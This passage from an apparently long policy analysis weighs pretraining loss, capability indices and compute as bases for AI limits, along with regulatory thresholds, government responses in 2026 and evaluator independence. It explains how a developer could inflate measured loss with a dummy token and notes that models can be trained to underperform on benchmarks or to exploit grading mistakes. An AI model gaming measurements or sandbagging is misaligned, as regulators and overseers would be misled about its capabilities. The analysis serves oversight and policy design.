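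GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one, so companies that want to agree on a limit in that range may have little time to do so.

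Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects efficiency gains in pretraining. If a company finds a way for a model to learn more from the same number of operations, the compute stays the same but the loss falls. For this reason, a METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought loss was a much better basis for limits than compute alone.

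### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but he raised three objections to using loss as a limit.

He first pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning models o1 and o3 all have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, according to a Sina Finance article from December 2026, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet likewise had almost the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

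OpenAI's published curve supports Kaplan on this point. Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. A regulator tracking only the loss would have seen very little change. But Pachocki proposed limits based on both loss and other measurements, so the objection is stronger against loss alone than against his whole plan.

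Kaplan's next objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. For example, a developer could add a meaningless token to the model's vocabulary and train the model to give it half of the probability at every step. Every real word would then get half its former probability, which would raise the loss by 0.69, measured in natural logarithms. The product's software would block the token, so users would get the same answers as before. A model with a loss of 0.76 would appear to have a loss of 1.45, far worse than GPT-3.5's. An inspector would probably notice a trick this crude, but subtler changes to the training data or the training method might pass as ordinary engineering.

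The last objection is that if a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the more dangerous of the two stages. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for whatever earns a high score, including exploiting a grading mistake. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lawmakers could weaken the incentive to shift toward reinforcement learning by combining a limit on loss with one on total compute, since a count like California's includes that stage. Kaplan would instead track loss alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

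### Why the two companies' values can't be compared

OpenAI's figure of 0.76 is not on the same scale as the values on Anthropic's curve. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. OpenAI uses a set of its own code that it keeps out of training. Code is easier to predict than a novel because it is full of repeated patterns, so a model will have different losses on the two.

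The way a company divides text into tokens also changes the result. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. A company whose software splits the passage into 100 tokens reports a loss of 1.2 per token, while one whose software splits it into 150 reports 0.8. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that even OpenAI's own series may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

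A common limit would therefore require testing every model on the same text, which would have to stay secret so that nobody trained on it. Testers would also need access to each model as it was at the end of pretraining, because reinforcement learning changes how a model predicts text. Customers normally get only the finished model, so an outside tester could not calculate the loss without the company's help.

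### How much a limit on loss would slow progress

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure what such a limit would miss. He studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 with open weights (weights anyone can download). He calculated the perplexity of each one's underlying pretrained model on text newer than any of their training data, correcting for differences in how the models split text into tokens. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on a capability index from its log-perplexity and release date.

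At the same perplexity, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52% (interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved over the same period. The results were similar whether Ivanov used web pages, code or a mixture of other text, which partly answers critics who worried that OpenAI had measured its loss only on code.

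If the result also applied to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. An improvement that now takes a year would take about 23 months, with an interval of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov is unsure whether the result does apply to them. The developers of the 19 models were free to work on better pretraining. Under a cap, they would have shifted that effort to reinforcement learning and to giving models more time to reason, so progress would probably continue at more than 52% of its former speed. A government that wanted more time to prepare might still find a slowdown of a third or a half useful.

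### How a capability index works

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which Ivanov used, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate how difficult each benchmark is. The method NIST proposed for single benchmarks is similar, but estimates the difficulty of individual questions. A simple average of scores would be misleading because developers test their models on different benchmarks, and 60% on a hard benchmark may show more capability than 90% on an easy one.

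In a basic version, the share of tasks that a model solves is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one a difficulty of 2. A model with an ability of 1 would solve 73% of the easy tasks and 27% of the hard ones. If a second model has taken only the hard test and solved half of it, it has an ability of 2. Both models are now on the same scale, even though the second never took the easy test. It would be expected to score 88% there. Saturated tests contribute little because they barely separate strong models. Models with abilities of 5 and 6 would score 99.3% and 99.8% on the easy test, and a few faulty questions could hide that difference.

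Anthropic uses a version of this method that includes its private tests. It introduced this version in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method.

An index measures the finished model, so it includes the effects of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that from April 2024 the best score rose almost twice as fast as before, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat then. In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, without a matching break in the indices. METR has suggested that this is because models differ in how well they use a long written answer, which matters on most benchmarks but not when a model predicts one token at a time. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026)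 stresses that this is still only a hypothesis. Until somebody explains the gap, a regulator who follows just one of these measures may miss a real change.

The main weakness of an index is that one number hides which abilities a model has. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A limit of 165 on the overall index would have covered only GPT-6 Astra, although Fable 5.1 was stronger in software engineering, the more worrying field because it is closer to hacking. The two-point overall lead may not be real. Epoch AI's estimate for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, was 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. If the newer intervals are similarly wide, the two models could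 easily be level. A general index also leaves out the biology of dangerous viruses unless someone adds tests of it.

### When a measure becomes a limit

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government uses it for control. Chip export rules are an example. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with the same computing power but a connection slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The A800 complied with the rule, and customers could still use it to train large models. The US government dropped connection speed from its criteria a year later.

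Developers can game any measure of AI. A developer that has to stay below a compute threshold can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which transfers some of the large model's ability using much less compute. Lawmakers can count the large model's compute as well, but officials then have to trace where the training data came from. Companies now want high scores on capability indices because these attract customers. If a high score brought legal duties, they would have a reason to test their models with poor prompts and short time limits, or to train them to fail particular benchmarks.

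Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider a limit on the compute a company uses to improve its models, in experiments as well as final training runs. Companies would be tempted to relabel such work as safety research or product development. The safest definition would count everything a company does, but safety research would then count against the limit. Westover and Sheffield prefer to exempt some kinds of work and, in doubtful cases, to count too much rather than too little.

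The ratings below are rough judgements based on this evidence. They suggest using compute to pick out models for attention before the models can be tested, and relying on compute less once they are finished.

| Measure | Closeness to risk | Ease of checking | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Low, and falling as training becomes more efficient | High with access to company records, low without | Medium: a very large run is hard to hide, but a company can get similar ability from a smaller one |
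| Pretraining loss | Low to medium: reflects efficiency gains but leaves out reinforcement learning | Medium to low: needs a shared secret text and the model as it was before reinforcement learning | Low: a company can worsen the number without weakening the model |
| Capability index | Medium: covers the finished model, but averages dangerous and harmless abilities | Medium: anyone with access can repeat the public tests, though results vary with the testers' effort | Low to medium: a developer can hold back a model's performance, but independent testers may draw it out |

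## How much certainty governments require before they regulate

A government needs less evidence to ask a company for a report than to ban its product. An unnecessary report wastes a few employees' time for some weeks, while an unnecessary ban deprives the company of income and its customers of the product's benefits. How reliable a measurement must be therefore depends on what officials plan to do with it, and on how much damage would follow if the danger was real and they did nothing.

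### A rule for acting under uncertainty

Officials can make two kinds of mistake. They can restrict a harmless model, which is a false alarm, or leave a dangerous one alone, which is a miss. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a miss, and *p* the probability that the model will cause serious harm unless the government acts. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × *M*. Acting is cheaper on average when

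*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose that delaying a harmless model costs $1 billion and failing to delay a dangerous one costs $50 billion. The line is then 1/51, or about 2%. An estimate that the probability lies between 5% and 20% is very imprecise, but it is good enough, because the whole range is above the line. An estimate of 1% to 10% is narrower and yet not good enough, because the true value could be on either side. (Officials who trusted the middle of that range, 5.5%, could still act on it. The width matters when nobody can vouch for any one value inside it.)

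Courts use similar thresholds. In most civil cases, a claimant must show that a claim is more likely true than not, which makes sense if the two possible mistakes are equally bad. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 91%. With severe AI risks, failing to prevent harm is usually worse than regulating needlessly, so the threshold for regulation is low. Requiring harm to be more likely than not before the government acts implies that a needless restriction is at least as bad as the disaster.

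The rule depends on accurate cost estimates. If the delay would prevent only half of the $50 billion in damage, the threshold rises to 1/26, or 3.8%. If the damage could be anywhere from $5 billion to $500 billion, the threshold could be anywhere from 17% down to 0.2%, and an estimated probability of 5% to 20% no longer settles whether to delay. Uncertainty this wide is realistic, since the top of the published range for ransomware losses was about 200 times the bottom. Better estimates of severity may help officials as much as better estimates of probability.

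### From briefing ministers to banning a model

The table applies the rule to four decisions about the same model, with invented costs in billions of dollars.

| Decision | Cost if the danger is not real | Loss prevented if it is real | Act if the probability exceeds | Evidence that might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief ministers | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1% | One well-documented test or incident |
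| Require the developer to report | 0.05 | 5 | 1% | A rough screening score, or training compute |
| Delay the release by three months | 1 | 50 | 2% | A test that shows a dangerous ability, checked for cheating |
| Ban the model | 40 | 60 | 40% | Several kinds of evidence that serious harm is likely in actual use |

The 40% threshold for a ban is too low, because the government could choose the delay instead. Compared with a delay, a ban costs an extra $39 billion if the model is harmless and prevents an extra $10 billion of damage if it is dangerous. A ban is therefore better only if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 39/49, or about 80%. A government that can take milder measures needs much stronger evidence for a ban than one that can only ban or do nothing.

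Regulators can also use the rule to judge whether a test is worth running. In the earlier example of a hacking test, a pass raised the probability that a model could break into modestly defended networks to 97%, and a failure lowered it to 23%. Suppose that one in ten models with this ability would cause serious harm. The probability of harm is then 9.7% after a pass and 2.3% after a failure. Both figures are above the 2% threshold for a delay and far below the threshold for a ban, so the regulator should order the delay and refuse the ban whatever the result. The result would matter only for a measure whose threshold lies between 2.3% and 9.7%. Before commissioning an expensive evaluation, officials could ask which result would change their decision.

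No government has published a numerical rule for how much certainty it requires before regulating AI, but we can infer roughly how much from the laws, orders and statements governments have published.

### The EU's risk tiers

The EU has gone furthest in prescribing how companies should turn measurements into decisions. Companies that sign its voluntary code of practice agree, under the Safety and Security chapter, to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over the model. They can express these estimates in numbers, such as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or in words, such as "unlikely" and "high".

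The company then sets risk tiers for each danger. It must define them mainly by what the model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. For hacking, the lowest tier might cover a model that explains known attacks, the next a model that helps a skilled attacker work faster, and the highest a model that takes over a defended network alone. The company must also explain which tiers count as acceptable and why. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must not proceed with the model until it has reduced the risk, and it may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market.

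The code also requires a safety margin, which should allow for the limits of the tests and for uncertainty about the safeguards. Suppose the highest tier starts at solving 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and other competent teams might score up to ten points higher than the company did. A company that measured 42% would then have to treat its model as having reached that tier. Because uncertainty counts against release, the developer bears the burden of proof.

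How strict the code is depends largely on the companies, because they write their own tiers. Two developers could put equally capable models in different tiers and both follow the code. Companies can also describe probabilities in words, so one may use "unlikely" to mean 1 in 10 and another to mean 1 in 10,000, which fall on opposite sides of a 2% threshold.

The AI Act sets the standards of evidence for the Commission, which has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2026. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk across the EU. The Commission can then evaluate the model. If the evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce that risk and, where necessary, to restrict or withdraw the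 model. These standards don't require proof that harm has happened or is more likely than not. But nobody has defined them numerically, and European courts may not interpret them until a company challenges a decision.

### The American order and the withdrawals of June 2026

Under its stated policy, the American government demands very little from developers. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026 and published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, the order tells agencies to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which officials use to decide whether a system is a "covered frontier model". The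 government asks developers of such models to give it up to 30 days with a new one before other trusted partners, such as power grid operators, receive it.

The length of the review was negotiated. A May draft allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days is enough time to run existing tests but not to build one like the British institute's hardest network, which took five months, so the government will learn most about the dangers it already has tests for.

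Trump's executive order on AI oversight did not define "covered frontier model" and gave agencies 60 days to do so. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen considered defining the term both the most consequential part of the order and the hardest to carry out. According to the Congressional Research Service, a voluntary review could miss dangers if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

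Ten days after the order, the government took a much harsher measure, apparently on much thinner evidence. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Mythos 5 and to Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had opened to the public. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the directive as a halt to foreign use, but it forced Anthropic to withdraw both models until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban chaotic.

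*Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports that the government apparently made the decision because Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. It concludes that the government had no formal testing process behind the decision and no agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous. It adds that it is hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked, since the administration and Anthropic were already in conflict.

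The withdrawal could have been justified even on weak evidence. If 19 days without the models cost customers and Anthropic $500 million, and failing to stop a real danger would have cost $50 billion, withdrawal was worthwhile at any probability of that danger above about 1%. A credible report that people could get round the safeguards of a very capable hacking model might well have raised the probability above that. But officials published neither their estimate of the probability nor their threshold for acting, so outsiders can't judge whether they were right. Acting after the release also made a false alarm more expensive, because customers already relied on the models.

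Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. It launched the model generally after the administration gave its approval, which Axios reported on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. The left-leaning think tank holds that these steps together create a licensing regime, though no single one does, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The order expressly states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence.

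Adam Conner, who wrote that analysis, made the same case in the legal publication Lawfare in October, so the two articles represent one opinion. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear which models the government's framework covers, since officials have not released it. Others independently reached a similar view. Transformer calls the result the worst version of a licensing system, and *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm Stratfor, warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Before 12 June, however, the Washington think tank CSIS had interpreted the order in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* as a sign that the administration had little desire to regulate.

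"Licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened that summer, when two leading developers could not sell a new model freely until officials agreed. But two cases within a month are weak evidence of a lasting system, and a licence normally comes with published conditions that an applicant can meet. The administration has since returned to voluntary measures. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms for the companies as "police yourselves". President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

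The United States reviews AI models without any evidence that they are dangerous, because the review is voluntary. When it uses compulsion, it relies on national security powers, and nobody outside government knows how much evidence it requires before using them.

### Britain, China and India

In February 2024, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* accepted that every country would eventually need binding rules, but only "once understanding of risk has matured". Ministers argued that acting earlier would deprive the country of some of AI's benefits and leave it unable to adapt quickly to new risks. They also made a case for binding requirements on the few organisations that develop the most capable general-purpose systems. They did not define mature understanding or name a test result or incident that would demonstrate it, so a government could use this standard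 to delay binding rules indefinitely.

That was a Conservative government. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it took office in July 2024, but had passed no such law by December 2026. In September 2026 the government declined to support a bill to ban superintelligent AI, which it did not consider the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI.

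Burnham's language is a real departure from the 2024 document, which treated the risks as something to understand before acting. Burnham wants states to commit to a principle now. The difference is smaller on domestic law. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill. The government, which was waiting for better knowledge in 2024, is waiting for other countries in 2026, and British developers still have no binding duties of this kind.

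China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, nonbinding guidance that a national standards committee published in September 2025, proposes grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is, and how widely it is used. The same model would get different grades for advising one laboratory and for running a national payment network. These grades track risk more closely than capability tiers do because they reflect how many people a failure could affect.

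Chinese law already requires some testing before release, mostly of what a chatbot writes. Providers of public generative AI services that can influence opinion must carry out a security assessment. Under the accompanying technical standard, the model must answer at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. With 1,000 independent questions, the margin of error at 90% is about 2 percentage points. The authorities can set a precise pass mark because reviewers judge the text itself, including whether it breaks political rules. They can't measure as precisely whether a model would help someone attack a power station.

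India puts more weight on harm that has already occurred. The AI Governance Guidelines that its IT ministry released in November 2025 state that innovation should take priority over caution when other things are equal, and that existing laws are enough for now. They recommend an Indian risk assessment system based on empirical evidence of harm, and a national incident database to provide that evidence. This standard works reasonably well for fraud or faked videos, which cause many small losses that officials can count before the total becomes very large, but it works badly for a rare catastrophe, because a few years without one are little evidence of how large the risk is.

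### Should governments wait for better measurement?

The case for waiting depends partly on the claim that premature rules do lasting damage, and there is good evidence that they can. The EU's compute threshold, for example, already matches less closely the abilities it was meant to identify. A law based on the wrong measure may be worse than none if it lets officials believe they have dealt with the problem. But the damage depends on the kind of rule. A duty to report incidents does not become harmful when tests improve, and legislators can give a stricter rule an expiry date. The June withdrawals had faults, but they lasted less than three weeks.

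The case for waiting also assumes that measurement will improve enough to justify the delay. Methods have improved, but models have changed faster, and even AISI's hardest network was soon too easy for the strongest models. Governments may also never get some of the missing evidence without regulation, because near misses and real attack rates are known mainly to companies, many of which will report them only if a law requires it.

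Even once good evidence appeared, governments might not react in time, because ordinary legislation is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. The US Congress passed its main reform of financial regulation in July 2010, almost two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a full day to say hello. He made the point about timing more directly in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

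Governments act faster when they already have emergency powers, as the Commerce Department showed. This is a serious argument for waiting, because a state that can withdraw a model within days needs less protection in advance than one that must first pass a law. But withdrawal works only while the developer controls the model. Once a company has let people download a model's weights, or someone has stolen them, no order can get every copy back. Withdrawal also does not help when the harm is complete before officials hear of it.

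Whether a government should act now or wait for more evidence depends partly on how soon the harm could arrive. Suppose a false alarm costs $1 billion and a miss costs $50 billion, as before, and the probability of harm is 5%. Acting now has an expected cost of 0.95 × $1 billion, or $950 million. The government could instead wait for a study that will show for certain whether the model is dangerous. Let *f* be the chance that the harm, if it is coming at all, arrives before the study is finished and the government has responded. Waiting then has an expected cost of 0.05 × *f* × $50 billion, or $2.5 billion × *f*, so it is better than acting now only if *f* is below 38%.

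If the government can instead impose a temporary measure that lasts only until the study is finished and costs a fifth as much, acting has an expected cost of $190 million, and waiting is better only if *f* is below about 8%. People can therefore agree on the probability and cost of harm but disagree about whether to act. Supporters of early action think that harm could occur before the evidence is available and that a precaution is easy to lift. Opponents expect warning signs before any harm and think that temporary rules tend to become permanent.

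The second fear has some basis, since agencies and companies build their work around a rule and then have reasons to keep it. An expiry date that only a new vote can extend would help. The evidence from 2026 supports early action on hacking more than on biology. AI agents have already broken into real systems during tests, and models' hacking abilities have risen from one release to the next within months. No trial has yet shown a comparable jump in what beginners can do in a laboratory, though the best trial is too old to provide much evidence about current models.

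### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that Congress legislate on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human control, and pacing of the most advanced development. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, the plan includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. It would also let the government block training or releases. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because it would delay great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

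Amodei argues that the probability of an AI disaster is not fixed, because it depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can inspect the model, and whether it will hold the model back. On this view, a test is worth requiring even when it estimates the risk poorly, because a developer who finds a fault can repair it before release.

Amodei argues that the testing must be mandatory because only a law can ensure that every company complies. Careful companies may test their models anyway, but the others matter most. Suppose four careful developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, while a fifth has a 20% chance and declines to join a voluntary scheme. The scheme would cover four fifths of the companies but only a sixth of the expected disasters. Anthropic has taken some of the plan's steps on its own, and it recently postponed the first stage of training its next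 model by six weeks, but it can't make its competitors do the same.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a powerful company is shaping rules to suit itself. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks objects that the plan's requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell a single family of models. He thinks they would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting. Sacks is an adviser, and his views are not a formal decision of the US government.

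Sacks's objection is sound if the law covers everyone, because the cost of assessment would fall hardest on small firms. Suppose a full assessment costs $5 million per model. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue and one new model a year would spend 0.05% of its revenue, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend a quarter. A firm that adapts models for 50 business customers would pay $250 million if each version needed its own assessment. In October Sacks had attacked an earlier bill on similar grounds, describing it as written by Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

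A higher compute threshold would be an imperfect solution, because at 10²⁶ operations the law would miss most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. California's use of company revenue better answers the objection about fixed costs, and the five principles don't rule it out. But VandeHei and Allen mention that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, particularly ones that anyone can download and alter. A law that exempts small companies will let some dangerous models through, so legislators have to decide how many they will accept.

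The charge of capture is also about motive, and the evidence on motive is mixed. A rule that slows every company equally protects whoever is ahead, and Anthropic is among the leaders. But the plan would let officials block Anthropic's own models, and in June the company lost two of them for 19 days to an administration it was already fighting. OpenAI, its main competitor, has also called for shared limits. Even if the proposal is self-interested, it can still be correct. It is sensible to distrust the details that the company could most easily skew in its favor, such as thresholds and exemptions, and to have someone else write them.

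Sacks would rather rely on the courts than on a system of government approval. In September he argued that product liability should discipline AI developers, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying that fears about AI are "becoming a panic". The EU is also introducing strict liability, but in addition to its AI Act. The liability rules apply from 9 December 2026.

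An advantage of liability is that nobody has to predict harm, because courts judge harm that has already happened. But the measurement problem then moves to court, where a company whose network was attacked would have to show that the attackers used a particular model and that the model made a difference, which is often impossible. Liability is also a weaker deterrent for the largest harms. A developer worth $20 billion that causes $200 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest.

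Another objection to mandatory testing is that governments will misuse it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued that companies could share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. It warned that later administrations will use a well-intentioned regulatory choke point as a tool of political power. The June withdrawals support that fear, but they also show that avoiding a new law does not prevent misuse, because the government acted against Anthropic without any AI licensing law. The Center for American Progress sees the same danger but wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models. The government would have to disclose its reasons, courts could review the decision, and Congress might be able to overturn it.

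The parts of Amodei's plan need different amounts of evidence. Testing and risk assessment by large developers cost little compared with the possible damage, so a probability of harm of around 1% would justify them, and current measurements support a probability that high for hacking. The wait of 60 to 90 days resembles the delay in the table, which has a threshold of a few per cent. The power to block a model permanently should have a threshold much closer to that for a ban, and no published measurement of a frontier model comes close to meeting it. Congress could let officials stop a release for a fixed period when a model fails a test, and require them to produce better evidence or lift the order when the period ends.

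## What makes a measurement credible to the public

A government that stops the release of an AI model will have to explain its reasons to people who cannot run the tests themselves and must decide whether to believe someone else's figures. Credibility means the grounds an audience has for believing a measurement it did not make. It is different from accuracy, which depends only on whether the figures are right.

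A conclusion can be right even if the evidence offered for it is poor. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found that the report's evidence did not establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report.

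People outside an AI company can judge a claim about its model by asking how likely the source would be to make the claim if it were false. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and a tester then declares it safe. If the tester clears 90% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones, the probability of danger falls to about 3%. If a second tester clears the same share of safe models but 80% of dangerous ones, because it has too little information or dislikes giving bad news, its declaration lowers the probability only to about 18%. Both testers may make the same true statement about this model, but the second tester's statement is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

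### Trust in companies and belief in their figures

People who generally distrust an AI company may still believe a particular figure it publishes. When Anthropic admitted in September that its first search of its test logs had missed a break-in, people had good reason to believe the admission, because a company gains little by inventing such a failure. Trust in the company matters more when the news is good, because the company would like to publish good news whether or not it is true.

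Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people trust the AI industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. These questions measure only general trust. Someone with little confidence in regulation might still believe a government laboratory's test result.

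A Gallup survey of about 3,100 American adults in spring 2025 came closer to the question of measurement. About seven in ten thought independent experts should conduct safety tests of AI systems, but this doesn't show that people would believe the results. A better survey would show everyone the same safety finding, tell them at random that it came from the company, an outside group or a government institute, and compare how many believed it in each case. Both surveys predate the break-ins of 2026, which may have changed people's views.

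### Independence of the measurer

An evaluator is independent if its income, access and future work do not depend on the result. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic wrote that it wants outside evaluators because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, as some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. It instead lets evaluators see the information and report their conclusions.

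Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. When it announced this arrangement, Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). With pooled funding, several companies would pay into a common fund that chose the evaluators, so no evaluator would lose a client by criticising one of the companies.

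A company's power to choose its auditor may be a bigger problem than the fact that it pays the auditor. Suppose each of five honest auditors has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If the company must publish the first auditor's report, the fault goes unreported 30% of the time. If it can consult all five privately and publish the most favourable report, the fault goes unreported 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵, assuming independent errors), so a favourable report is very weak evidence that the fault is absent.

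*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules to keep auditors independent of the companies they audit. Auditors would work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, disclose their financial relationships, and observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and industry. A separate body would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. This idea comes from American accounting, where a nonprofit board oversees the firms that audit listed companies. The group that published the proposal in January includes staff of several evaluation organisations.

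METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, but some critics still don't consider it independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the conflict-of-interest rules for accountants. METR also lacks the legal authority of the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR does have.

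Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a grave danger. People who distrust that movement may expect its members to exaggerate risks, while Gyges expects METR to be too gentle. A single evaluator is unlikely to satisfy both kinds of critic, but they might believe a finding if two evaluators with opposite reputations agree on it.

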